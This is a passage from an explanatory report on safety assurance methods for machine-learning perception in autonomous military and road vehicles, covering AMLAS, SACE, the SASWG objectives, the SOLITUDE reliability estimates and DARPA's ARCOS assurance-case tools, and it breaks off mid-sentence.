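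The Adelard team knew this and asked for evidence, but their own examples also assume that sensors fail independently. They suggest that two cameras, each with a recall of 0.85, would both miss a vehicle 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). If the cameras had identical blind spots, the figure would be 15%. Five independent sensors that each find 90% of objects would find 99.1% by majority vote, but all five may miss an object that was absent from their training data. The team argues that rain is less dangerous in this respect because it tends to make sensors disagree, which exposes the errors.

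Experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others repeatedly found that supposedly diverse components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of notes from an earlier project on which the templates draw. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reached a similar preliminary conclusion about neural networks, even those using different sources of data, but did not test sensors as different as cameras and radar.

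Engineers could test the monitor directly by collecting the sensor's failures and checking whether the monitor catches them. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, they would need about 300 failures, and the monitor would have to catch all of them. If the sensor fails once in 100 encounters, collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 encounters, so testing the monitor separately would not reduce the amount of testing needed. Engineers can find failures faster by searching a simulator for hard cases, but those cases must resemble the ones the vehicle will meet.

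Design offers indirect evidence of independence. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the guards a different type of input and a separate computer, and checking for shared dependencies such as satellite positioning. They also allow engineers to make a weaker claim by justifying some degree of dependence and including it in the calculation. That seems the most honest approach for a camera and a guard that reads the same images. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that most monitors report only whether something has broken a limit, so they rarely provide the numbers this approach requires.

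The best way around the problem is to make the monitor very simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component with a known failure rate and a simple one that may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Suppose engineers are 99% sure the monitor is perfect, and assume the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor fails every time the sensor does. The pair's failure rate is then at most the 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect times the sensor's failure rate of 1 in 100. This again gives 1 in 10,000, without assuming that failures are independent. Doubts about the two components can still be linked, for example if one team misread the same requirement for both.

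Few monitors are simple enough for this argument. A program that stops the supply vehicle whenever a laser detects something solid within 10 metres might be, but it would also stop for every bush and crate. A monitor that has to recognise people is not simple enough. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting monitors use the learned component's output, which run-time assurance normally forbids, and derive the conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. A safety case that used their design would have to show that the vehicle meets those conditions.

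## 2021 to 2022: York's method for machine learning and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

The Dstl templates set out the claims a project should make about a learned sensor, but don't specify which tasks will produce the evidence or when to do them. In February 2021, the month Adelard finished the templates, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method built around those tasks. York later added a companion method, SACE, for the whole vehicle or aircraft. Meanwhile, a group of safety engineers was compiling objectives that any safety argument for an autonomous system should meet.

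The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and the university funded AMLAS through their Assuring Autonomy International Programme. Dstl contributed expertise. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, thank two Dstl staff, Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks, among the reviewers who commented on a draft. Ashmore had also led an earlier survey of assurance methods for machine learning, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, call the initial basis for AMLAS.

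### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component, mainly one that developers train on labelled examples before it enters service. It assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards of the whole system. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in an argument template (York calls it an "argument pattern") in Goal Structuring Notation.

| Stage | What it produces | Main claim in its argument pattern |
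|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets those requirements in its defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that developers can train and test against | The model meets the component's requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and three separate data sets | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The way developers built the model is sufficient |
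| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests, mathematical proofs or both | The model meets each safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors and results of tests in the whole system | The installed component still meets its requirements |

The patterns combine into one safety case. The claim from the first stage splits into a branch about development, which runs through the requirements to the verification results, and a branch about deployment. The data and learning patterns attach to the development branch at "assurance claim points", which mark where a reader needs further reasons for confidence. For example, a good test result supports the claim that the model meets a requirement, and the data pattern gives reasons to trust the images behind that result.

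Developers train the model on the first of the three data sets and check it on the second. A separate team holds the third and must keep it from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model until it passed those examples without fixing the general weakness. This team is supposed to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as unusual combinations of bad weather and poor light.

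AMLAS also accepts mathematical proof as evidence. But York's researchers, like Adelard, put limited weight on proofs about tiny changes to an image, which show little about how the model will perform in rain.

### A 93% requirement from start to finish

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents what the team believes is the first full use of AMLAS by people outside York. The team came from Swedish research institutes and engineering companies. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian.

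**Scoping.** The car must brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The team identified two hazards: failing to brake for a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. It thought ghost braking could also be fatal, because the driver could not counteract it. The team deliberately chose easy operating conditions, with clear daylight, a rural road, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour.

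Under the safety requirements, the detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy when the radar predicts a collision in under four seconds. The distance makes sense because a car at top speed covers 78 metres in four seconds. The 93% figure is harder to defend because Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Their tests confirmed that their detector could reach 93%, but didn't establish that a detector which only just reaches it is safe enough.

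Paterson and colleagues later gave a better way to set such a figure, with stop signs as their example. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then estimate how many signs the car will pass, and how many images of each sign the detector must recognise for the car to stop in time. Paterson and colleagues arrive at 95% of images within 80 metres, though they don't show the arithmetic.

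Five of SMIRK's data requirements support the 93% figure. The images must cover a range of walking speeds, viewing angles and distances, as well as partly hidden pedestrians and the effects of system faults. The developers generated 4,928 simulated scenarios using eight human figures and put different figures in each data set, so they trained the detector without the child or the construction worker, who appeared only in the verification data.

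**Learning.** The team trained a small version of the YOLO detector. On the internal test data it scored 96.0% within 80 metres, but it mistook too many cones and spheres for people. SMIRK uses a second network, an anomaly detector, to reject images unlike those in the training data. This brought the false detections below the limit, and the score fell to 95.9%.

For verification, engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model tested it on the third data set. It scored 96.1% alone and 94.4% with the anomaly detector, so it passed both times. These scores are percentages of all images, including some with no pedestrian. Of the images that contained a pedestrian, the model found 99.9% alone and 98.0% with the anomaly detector.

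**Deployment.** The team put the detector into the simulated car and ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. The car began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away, too close for the car to stop. The car also ignored the objects in all 13 scenarios designed to provoke ghost braking.

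Unlike the supply vehicle's monitor, the anomaly detector can prevent the car from braking. On the verification images within 80 metres, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Images of one type of pedestrian, the construction worker, made up 92% of the extra misses. The system missed almost none of these images without the anomaly detector and about 4% with it.

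That error is dangerous because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps treating it as an anomaly in later images. Four of the 25 scenarios included the worker, and the car braked in all four. But a system can meet an overall requirement of 93% and still perform poorly for one group of people, and the same problem could occur in a depot full of soldiers in unfamiliar clothing.

The safety case also gives inconsistent limits for missed pedestrians. A related requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector must not miss a pedestrian more than once. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results tables apply a limit of 3%. The complete system failed in 2.3% of sequences on the verification data, which is within the 3% limit but over the 1% limit. One figure may be a misprint, but the inconsistency remained even though the team had formally inspected its requirements and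 followed every stage of AMLAS.

### What users found difficult

Borg and colleagues found that even a detector for such easy conditions needed a large safety case. AMLAS required 34 items, including requirements, data sets, logs and completed arguments. The simulator had few realistic objects other than people, which limited the negative examples. Team members needed training to interpret the detector's scores. They also had to agree on the formula for choosing the best model, because it determines how many missed pedestrians are acceptable to avoid a false alarm.

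In medicine, the early stages were the hardest. Paterson and colleagues describe a project that applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and drug doses for patients with sepsis. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment before writing requirements for the software. In a separate project on prostate cancer diagnosis, new hazards emerged after deployment. The software could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit the hazard analysis.

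The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. AMLAS fits this less well because developers choose the reward in the learning stage, but the reward affects what the software tries and therefore what data it collects, and data collection belongs to the previous stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, using a simulated delivery vehicle as its example. It leaves the overlap between stages and a planned move to a physical robot for future work.

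There is little published evidence from defence. In the conference talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026), a safety engineer at Thales UK, describes aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. The approach requires stricter assurance as human supervision decreases and adds separate methods for finding hazards. The talk's summary includes no results. Paterson and colleagues list applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but for defence they cite only guidance from Dstl that AMLAS supported.

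On its page for the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy quotes a satisfied user at the space company Craft Prospect, which applied AMLAS to a simulated satellite mission for spotting wildfires. The endorsement is weak evidence because the method's owners chose it. The SMIRK study is more useful because outsiders published their whole safety case, which lets readers find its faults. Nobody appears to have compared similar projects with and without AMLAS, so its effect on safety is unknown.

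York's researchers acknowledge several open problems, including how to choose precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds. They have also revised the deployment stage so that engineers record their assumptions about the computer and software that will run the model, check those assumptions and repeat tests on the real equipment. A model that passed on a powerful workstation may perform worse after engineers compress it to fit a vehicle's computer.

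### SACE and the rest of the vehicle

A detector can meet all its requirements and still be part of an unsafe vehicle. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the parts of the argument that AMLAS assumes. The same York programme, with the same two funders, published SACE in mid-2022 (University of York, *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*, 2022). The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), revised the verification stage in July 2026.

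SACE has eight stages. Engineers define where the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, write a "safe operating concept" that specifies how the system must behave, and derive safety requirements from that concept. They then justify the design, deal with failures that could cause harm, plan for operation outside the intended conditions and verify the result.

The top of the argument has separate branches for operation inside and outside those conditions. For the invented supply vehicle, the first branch would cover autonomous driving along mown routes in daylight. The second would cover a soldier taking the controls, or the vehicle straying into long grass. Engineers must show that the vehicle can recognise the boundary of those conditions, hand over control safely and minimise risk outside them.

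Engineers then continue the argument down through the design. At each level, they provide evidence that the system meets a safety requirement, pass the requirement to the level below, or do both. A requirement to avoid people might become a requirement on the sensors and eventually one on the detector, where engineers begin using AMLAS.

SACE relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". A British defence project could presumably use the ALARP test with a limit on tolerable risk, but would still have to decide how much risk from a driverless vehicle people will tolerate. SACE covers only work done before deployment. It also covers only one system at a time, so a convoy or a swarm of drones would need additional analysis.

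### The club's objectives

The Safety-Critical Systems Club is an association for people who work in system safety. Its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) started before AMLAS. The first edition of the group's guide, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019), has 21 authors, including Dstl's Ashmore, who also worked on the second edition. The club's draft leaflet, *SCSC Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*, credits specialists from industry, government agencies and academia. The guide seems to have been a joint effort by these members, with no single sponsor.

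The first edition concentrated on the computation that makes a system autonomous. The second, SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2020), added objectives for the architecture around that computation and for the complete platform. A third followed in 2022. The latest edition, SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), concentrates on systems that use machine learning and leaves out staff competence, most legal questions and general safety engineering.

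The objectives set out what a project should achieve and leave the method open, so they work with any development process or style of safety argument. To keep them this general, the group sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and expects each project to explain and justify how it has interpreted them. This leaves the hardest decisions to the project. For example, a team could agree that its test images must be suitable without knowing how many images of crouching people it needs.

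The group also compared its third edition with other draft guidance. According to SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), a supporting document, members checked that their objectives matched the alternatives or that they could justify any omission.

### How the methods compare

| | Dstl templates | AMLAS | SACE | Club objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Argument templates with guidance | Process with argument patterns | Process with argument patterns | Checklist of objectives |
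| Covers | Whole system, with detail on a learned sensor and its monitor | One machine-learning component | Whole system, down to requirements for its subsystems | Computation, architecture and platform |
| Treatment of doubt | Engineers attach defeaters to claims and answer them | Engineers justify decisions and add arguments for confidence at marked points | As in AMLAS, especially for hazards and operating conditions | Projects justify how they interpret general terms |
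| Who paid | Dstl | Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York | The same York programme | Apparently no single sponsor |

Paterson and colleagues criticise the Dstl templates for not explaining how to connect development work to the safety argument. That is fair, and AMLAS is much more helpful to a developer deciding what to do next. They also class the templates as whole-system approaches that do not examine the machine-learning parts in detail. This is less fair, because the sensor template has claims and defeaters about data, training and trials.

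The templates handle doubt better. Under AMLAS, engineers explain why their evidence is sufficient, which is the kind of task that Leveson warned would encourage confirmation bias. An independent verification team tries to make the model fail, but nobody is assigned to look for flaws in the argument. For SMIRK, more test images would not have revealed that the 93% figure came from an example, or that two versions of a requirement were inconsistent. A reviewer looking for defeaters might have found both problems by checking where each number came from.

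A project can combine these methods. For the supply vehicle, engineers could use SACE to derive the detector's requirements and AMLAS to produce the evidence, then give outsiders the finished argument along with the templates' tables of defeaters. This would take considerable work, given how much paperwork SMIRK needed for one pedestrian on an empty road.

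## 2021 to 2022: measuring the reliability of an underwater vehicle's classifier

The SMIRK team borrowed its 93% requirement from an example, which did not establish how accurate a detector needs to be. From 2020 to 2022, Dstl funded SOLITUDE, a project that sought a way to calculate such requirements for underwater vehicles and to estimate whether a trained network meets them. The project's web page, *SOLITUDE*, lists the University of Liverpool's partners as Heriot-Watt University, the National Oceanography Centre and Robin Bloomfield, the lead author of the Dstl templates.

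*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the method. Victoria Cox and Alec Banks, who co-wrote it, worked at Dstl, but the paper carries a notice that it does not represent MOD policy. Its safety case reuses Bloomfield and colleagues' requirements template and concentrates on the requirements that engineers can state as probabilities.

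### The probability of misclassification

An operational profile describes how often engineers expect each kind of input to occur in real use. Dong and colleagues combine it with the network's errors to get the probability that the next random input will be misclassified:

*λ* = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

Here *x* is one possible input, such as a camera image. Op(*x*) is the probability density of that input coming next, and *I*(*x*) is 1 if the network misclassifies it and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the probability of every input that the network misclassifies.

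Suppose 90% of the people the invented supply vehicle meets are standing and 10% are crouching. If its detector misses 1 in 1,000 standing people and 50 in 1,000 crouching ones, *λ* is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0059. On an exercise where half the soldiers are crouching, the same detector has a *λ* of 0.0255, more than four times as high, so a reliability figure means little without the operational profile used to calculate it.

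If the test images are a fair sample of real use, the ordinary test error already estimates *λ*. Dong and colleagues wanted more evidence because a very slight change to an image can change the network's answer. Many verification tools check only whether a given image has an adversarial example nearby, meaning a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. The Liverpool method instead estimates what share of the nearby images the network gets wrong. It compares each answer with the true label, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless.

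### A small example in four steps

The paper demonstrates the method on a challenge posed by the engineering company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the network must sort the points into two classes. If the classes stood for red and green traffic lights, mistaking red for green would be the dangerous error, but the example counts errors in both directions.

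1. **Divide the inputs into small regions.** The closest points with different labels are about 0.004 apart. The team therefore cuts the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004 and assumes that every point in a cell has the same true label.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** Software places a smooth hill of probability over each data point and adds the hills together. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, gives the probability that the next input falls there.
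3. **Estimate how often the network errs in each cell.** The software tries random points in the cell and counts the wrong answers. If the cell contains labelled data, their label is taken as the truth. If it is empty, the network's most common answer there becomes the true label. A cell with conflicting labels gets an error rate of 100%.
4. **Combine the results.** The software multiplies each cell's error rate by its probability and adds up the products.

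The resulting mean estimate is 0.0049, or about 5 errors in 1,000 inputs. An unweighted average over the cells gives 0.0030. The weighted figure is higher because most of the errors are near the boundary between the two classes, where many of the data points also lie.

A safety case needs an upper bound as well as a mean. The paper's formula for 97.5% confidence is the mean plus 1.96 times the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so a variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.0088. The paper prints 0.004899, which is the result of adding 1.96 times the variance instead. The same formula and figures appear in Dong and Huang's accepted manuscript, so the mismatch did not arise in typesetting. The mismatch also affects the two other sets of points the team tried. The last column of the table applies the formula to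 the published variances, which are heavily rounded, so its figures are approximate.

| Data | Test error | Mean estimate | Printed upper bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 |

If the requirement allowed at most 6 errors in 1,000, the networks for the Siemens challenge and the dense data would meet it under the printed bounds but not under the corrected ones.

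The test error is a bigger worry, because in the Siemens example it is nearly four times the mean estimate and well above even the corrected bound. Dong and colleagues explain that these networks are very stable, so the share of errors within the cells is low. But they also assume that their data represent real use, in which case the test error should be close to *λ*.

The rule for empty cells may account for much of the gap. If the network's boundary is slightly off, the network will misclassify every point between that boundary and the true one. Where those cells are empty, the rule treats the network's wrong answer as correct and counts no errors. With two classes, the estimated error rate of an empty cell can hardly exceed 50%, however bad the network is there. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and narrowest for the dense data, as would be expected if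 the rule were the cause. The paper acknowledges that the rule fails where the network does very badly, and suggests paying people to label more points.

### From points to camera images

The underwater vehicle's images have 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, so the space of possible images has almost 200,000 dimensions. That is too many to divide the space into cells and test them all, so the team trained a second network to compress each image into eight numbers, from which they estimated the operational profile. The team then chose images at random, tested many slight variations of each, and averaged the error rates, giving more weight to common kinds of image.

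This last step appears to count frequency twice. If engineers collected the images in real use, common kinds already appear more often, so a plain average over randomly chosen images would account for frequency. In the supply vehicle example, standing people are nine times as common as crouching ones. Giving each image of a standing person nine times the weight would make standing people count 81 times as much, and the estimate would fall from 0.0059 to about 0.0016. Extra weights make sense only if the images cover all kinds evenly and the frequencies come from a separate source.

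Results on two standard collections of small images show how far the estimate can depart from the test error. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the estimate was 0.05%, against a test error of 2.4% and an error of 0.5% even on its own training images. For photographs of everyday objects, it went the other way:

| Training | Test error | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
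| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

In adversarial training, developers train the network on images altered to fool it. For photographs, the first network has the lower test error, but the second does better on the new measure. The right choice between them depends on whether real images vary as the method assumes. It treats every small change to the pixels as equally likely, but a real camera is more likely to record changes in light or angle. Dong and colleagues say that a safety case would have to justify this assumption. Computing time also limits the method. Each region took 6.74 seconds for the photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide, so testing 25,000 regions one after another would take about two days.

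### Deriving a target for the classifier

An estimate of *λ* is useful only if engineers know how low *λ* must be. Dong and colleagues derive this limit from the hazards of the whole vehicle, which in their study inspects pipelines and other underwater equipment.

The first step is a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. Engineers take each flow of information in the vehicle and use guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to identify how it could go wrong. If the object detector misclassifies something and sends the path planner a wrong value, the vehicle might steer erratically, come too close to a pipeline or hit it. The study also includes suggested protections, such as acoustic guidance or keeping the greatest safe distance when the detector's output is uncertain.

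The engineers next write out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence and join the chains into a fault tree. The top of the tree is the accident or loss they want to prevent, here the loss of a safe distance. Basic failures, such as a misclassification or a broken thruster, are at the bottom. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below it can cause the event above it, and an "and" gate means that all of them must happen. Given a tolerable probability for the top event, engineers can work down the tree to set a limit on the probability of each basic failure.

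The paper's tree has no numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the vehicle may come too close to a pipeline in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, a probability of 0.001. Thruster and control failures account for 0.0004 of that, which leaves 0.0006 for perception errors. A perception error brings the vehicle too close only if the classifier is wrong and the sonar also fails to warn. If the sonar fails in 1 in 20 of the cases where the classifier is wrong, the classifier may be wrong in at most 0.0006 ÷ 0.05 = 0.012, or 12 in 1,000 encounters. If murky water impairs both, and the sonar fails in half of those cases, the limit drops to 1.2 in 1,000. If the classifier can't meet the limit, the team can retrain the network or improve another part, such as the sonar, and calculate again.

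These limits apply to encounters, but a camera takes many images of the same pipeline. Dong and colleagues therefore count only the first image in which an object is large enough to recognise. This gives one input per object, which makes it more reasonable to treat inputs as independent. Locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it afterwards need separate reliability measures, which the team left for future work.

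The team also had no tolerable probability to put at the top of the tree. Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers, whose rates of fatal accidents are known. The natural comparison for this vehicle is a diver or a person steering a remotely operated machine, but the team had no statistics on how often either comes too close to a pipeline or damages one, and it urged the industry to start collecting them. In slides for a project workshop, *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, Zhao (2021) expected regulators or standards to supply tolerable probabilities eventually. Until they do, engineers can complete every other step without knowing whether the classifier is reliable enough.

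### The underwater vehicle and the ground robot

The underwater study took place entirely in simulation. The team modelled a BlueROV2, a small vehicle with eight thrusters and a stereo camera, in a virtual copy of a laboratory wave tank. The vehicle had to follow a route, recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and then dock. It used a version of the YOLO detector to recognise the objects. The team collected the training images in a different, larger virtual pool, a sensible precaution against the detector memorising one tank. But the team also removed every image that contained more than one kind of object, because the method needs a single label per image, although images from a real seabed may contain several kinds.

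In the second study, the researchers used a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, which had to recognise five traffic signs. In both studies they compared ordinary training with adversarial training. The table shows average precision on test images, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Vehicle | Object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | Pipe | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Underwater | Docking cage | 0.91 | 0.71 |
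| Underwater | Mean of all six objects | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ground | Cross sign | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Ground | Stop sign | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Ground | One-way sign | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Ground | Mean of all five signs | 0.99 | 0.80 |

On the underwater vehicle, adversarial training reduced the estimated probability of misclassification even though precision fell. On the ground robot, the loss of precision was too large, with a reported fall from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, which matches the scores on the training images. Dong and colleagues warn that the training may have made this robot less reliable. This is probably the study's most practical finding, because a contractor who reports only that a network has become harder to fool may be leaving out that it has also become worse at its ordinary task, such as recognizing stop signs.

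Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers waste effort on adversarial examples the system will hardly ever meet, and should look for those relatively likely to occur in operation. Their short paper gives an initial design for this kind of testing.

On its web page, SOLITUDE promised demonstrations on two real underwater vehicles, a BlueROV and a larger Saab Seaeye Falcon. When Dong and colleagues wrote, a trial in a physical wave tank was still a plan. British defence has since had to assure a much larger vehicle. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, describe a fast-moving demonstrator programme whose engineers used linked digital models to design the vehicle and as the basis for its assurance case.

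### The assumptions and later work

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and discuss the weaknesses of each, which makes the paper much easier to review than most. They doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions. The three assumptions that matter most to a duty holder are that the data represent real use, that the estimates are independent, and that the true labels are known.

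The first often fails because developers tend to collect similar numbers of images of every object so that the network learns them all, and the resulting dataset doesn't show which objects are common. The paper suggests reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile in service. A military user has the added difficulty that the next deployment may be somewhere new.

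Later researchers have tried to express uncertainty about the operational profile instead of treating it as known. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies operational profiles to language models. It starts from a range of prior beliefs about reliability and reports a range of results. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends this to groups of language-model agents and also allows a range of profiles, since a short log of past use is rarely enough to establish a single one.

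The choice of profile can greatly change a reliability estimate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is nine-tenths like the first test could expect about 87% correct answers, while one with the opposite mix could expect about 59%. Zhao also cautions against counting small input variations as a separate risk when the test inputs are a fair sample of real use, because the sample already includes them. This caution applies to the earlier work of Dong and colleagues, who summed up reliability as "generalisability × robustness", meaning how well a network handles new inputs multiplied by how stable its answers are when those inputs change slightly.

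The method treats the estimated probabilities of neighbouring cells as independent, which is doubtful. In the Siemens example, the hill over each data point has a width setting of 0.2, or 50 cells, so one unusual point shifts many estimates together. The authors concede that the assumption is hard to justify but keep it to make the mathematics manageable. The true uncertainty is probably larger than their variance suggests, in which case even the corrected bound of 0.0088 is too low.

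Successive inputs in operation may also be related, which weakens any claim based on a count of failure-free trials. Salako and Muhammad (2026) derived the most cautious conclusion an assessor could draw when not quite sure that a safety monitor's decisions are independent, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. As failure-free decisions accumulated, confidence in the monitor first rose and then fell towards zero. Even an unreliable monitor can have a very long run of successes if conditions stay easy, so beyond some point a longer run stops being reassuring. For an underwater vehicle, a thousand failure-free hours in clear, still water would be such a run.

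Salako and Muhammad also found that it matters whether the log records the kind of failure, which for a monitor can be a missed danger or a false alarm. They considered a monitor that fails once after a very long run of successes. In one case, an assessor who allowed for the two kinds of failure separately needed about a thousand times as many further successes to regain confidence as one who combined them. With weaker prior evidence, no number of further successes was enough. A single figure for all misclassifications, as in the Siemens example, also ignores this distinction, although Dong and colleagues note that their method can treat dangerous errors separately.

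How to establish true labels remains the least settled problem. Salako and Muhammad left uncertain labels out of their model, and they point out that labels are hardest to establish when a monitor intervenes. If the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation.

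## 2019 to 2026: software that builds and checks assurance cases

Before a certifier can use a reliability estimate, test report or proof, somebody has to read it and work out which claim it supports. In May 2019 DARPA announced Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), a programme to automate more of this work. Its researchers built tools for assurance cases, which make the same kind of argument as safety cases but can also cover security and other properties. ARCOS dealt with military software in general, not machine learning in particular, but rechecking the argument quickly is even more useful when a project keeps retraining a network.

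### What ARCOS set out to speed up

Evaluators had to read so much documentation that their reviews could be superficial or incomplete, according to DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019). They differed in expertise and biases, and they had to interpret vague requirements. They also had to start again on a component already approved in one system each time it was used in another.

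GE Aerospace estimated in *GE Researchers Working to Speed Up Certification of Software* (2022) that recertifying modest code changes can take one year and cost $5 million. The estimate appears in a press release about GE's own $10.5 million ARCOS project, which DARPA was funding to solve this problem, and the release gives no worked example to support it.

*Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) reported that the plan was for four years of research in four areas. Teams in the first area produced evidence. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) described a way to generate evidence while engineers are still designing new software. GrammaTech (2020) announced a $7.6 million contract to produce evidence for software with parts available only in binary form, without readable source code.

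In the second area, storage, GE and the software company Galois built RACK, which gathers requirements, code, models and test results into one database and records how they relate. An engineer could use it to find requirements that have no test, for example. Teams in the third area built and assessed arguments. In the fourth, a team set the test problems and measured progress, and DARPA barred it from the other three areas so that nobody would evaluate their own work. The problems were to progress from a single software module to several interacting ones and then to a realistic military system.

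Vanderbilt University's software institute, ISIS, now hosts the results on a public website, which it announced in *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*. Anyone who creates an account can launch RACK there and follow a tutorial, according to the institute's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*.

### A stricter kind of argument

CLARISSA, one of the teams working on arguments, included Honeywell, SRI, Adelard and two universities. Its tools use Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of Claims, Arguments, Evidence that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

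In most assurance cases, the sub-claims make the claim above them more likely without guaranteeing it. Under Assurance 2.0, they should guarantee it, as the premises of a proof guarantee its conclusion. Engineers still write the sub-claims in ordinary language, and they put any condition that the guarantee depends on into a side claim.

In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues use evidence in two steps, first to support a claim about "something measured" and then to support a claim about "something useful". For the invented supply vehicle, the measured claim might be that the detector found all 200 crouching people in a set of test images. The useful claim is that it will find crouching people on the vehicle's routes. Engineers have to justify inferring the second claim from the first, and a weak test does the most harm at this step.

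They judge that move by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the useful claim were true than if it were false. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) works through an example with made-up probabilities. Correct software would pass a set of tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the software is correct. The example's other assumptions imply that the engineers were already 98.5% sure of the software before the tests, and a pass raises that to 99.5%. Almost all their confidence came from what they believed at the start, as it did with the Nimrod.

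The engineers must also search for defeaters and record them. If a defeater is right, they change the case or the system, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. If it is wrong, they keep it in the file with the answer, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) presents this search as a defence against confirmation bias. The case is finished when the reviewers are confident that no credible new information would change their verdict, a demanding test that software cannot apply for them.

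### How the checker handles a missing side claim

In CLARISSA, engineers draw the argument in ASCE, Adelard's commercial editor for safety cases. ASCE checks the argument's structure, then translates the argument into logic for a reasoning program called s(CASP).

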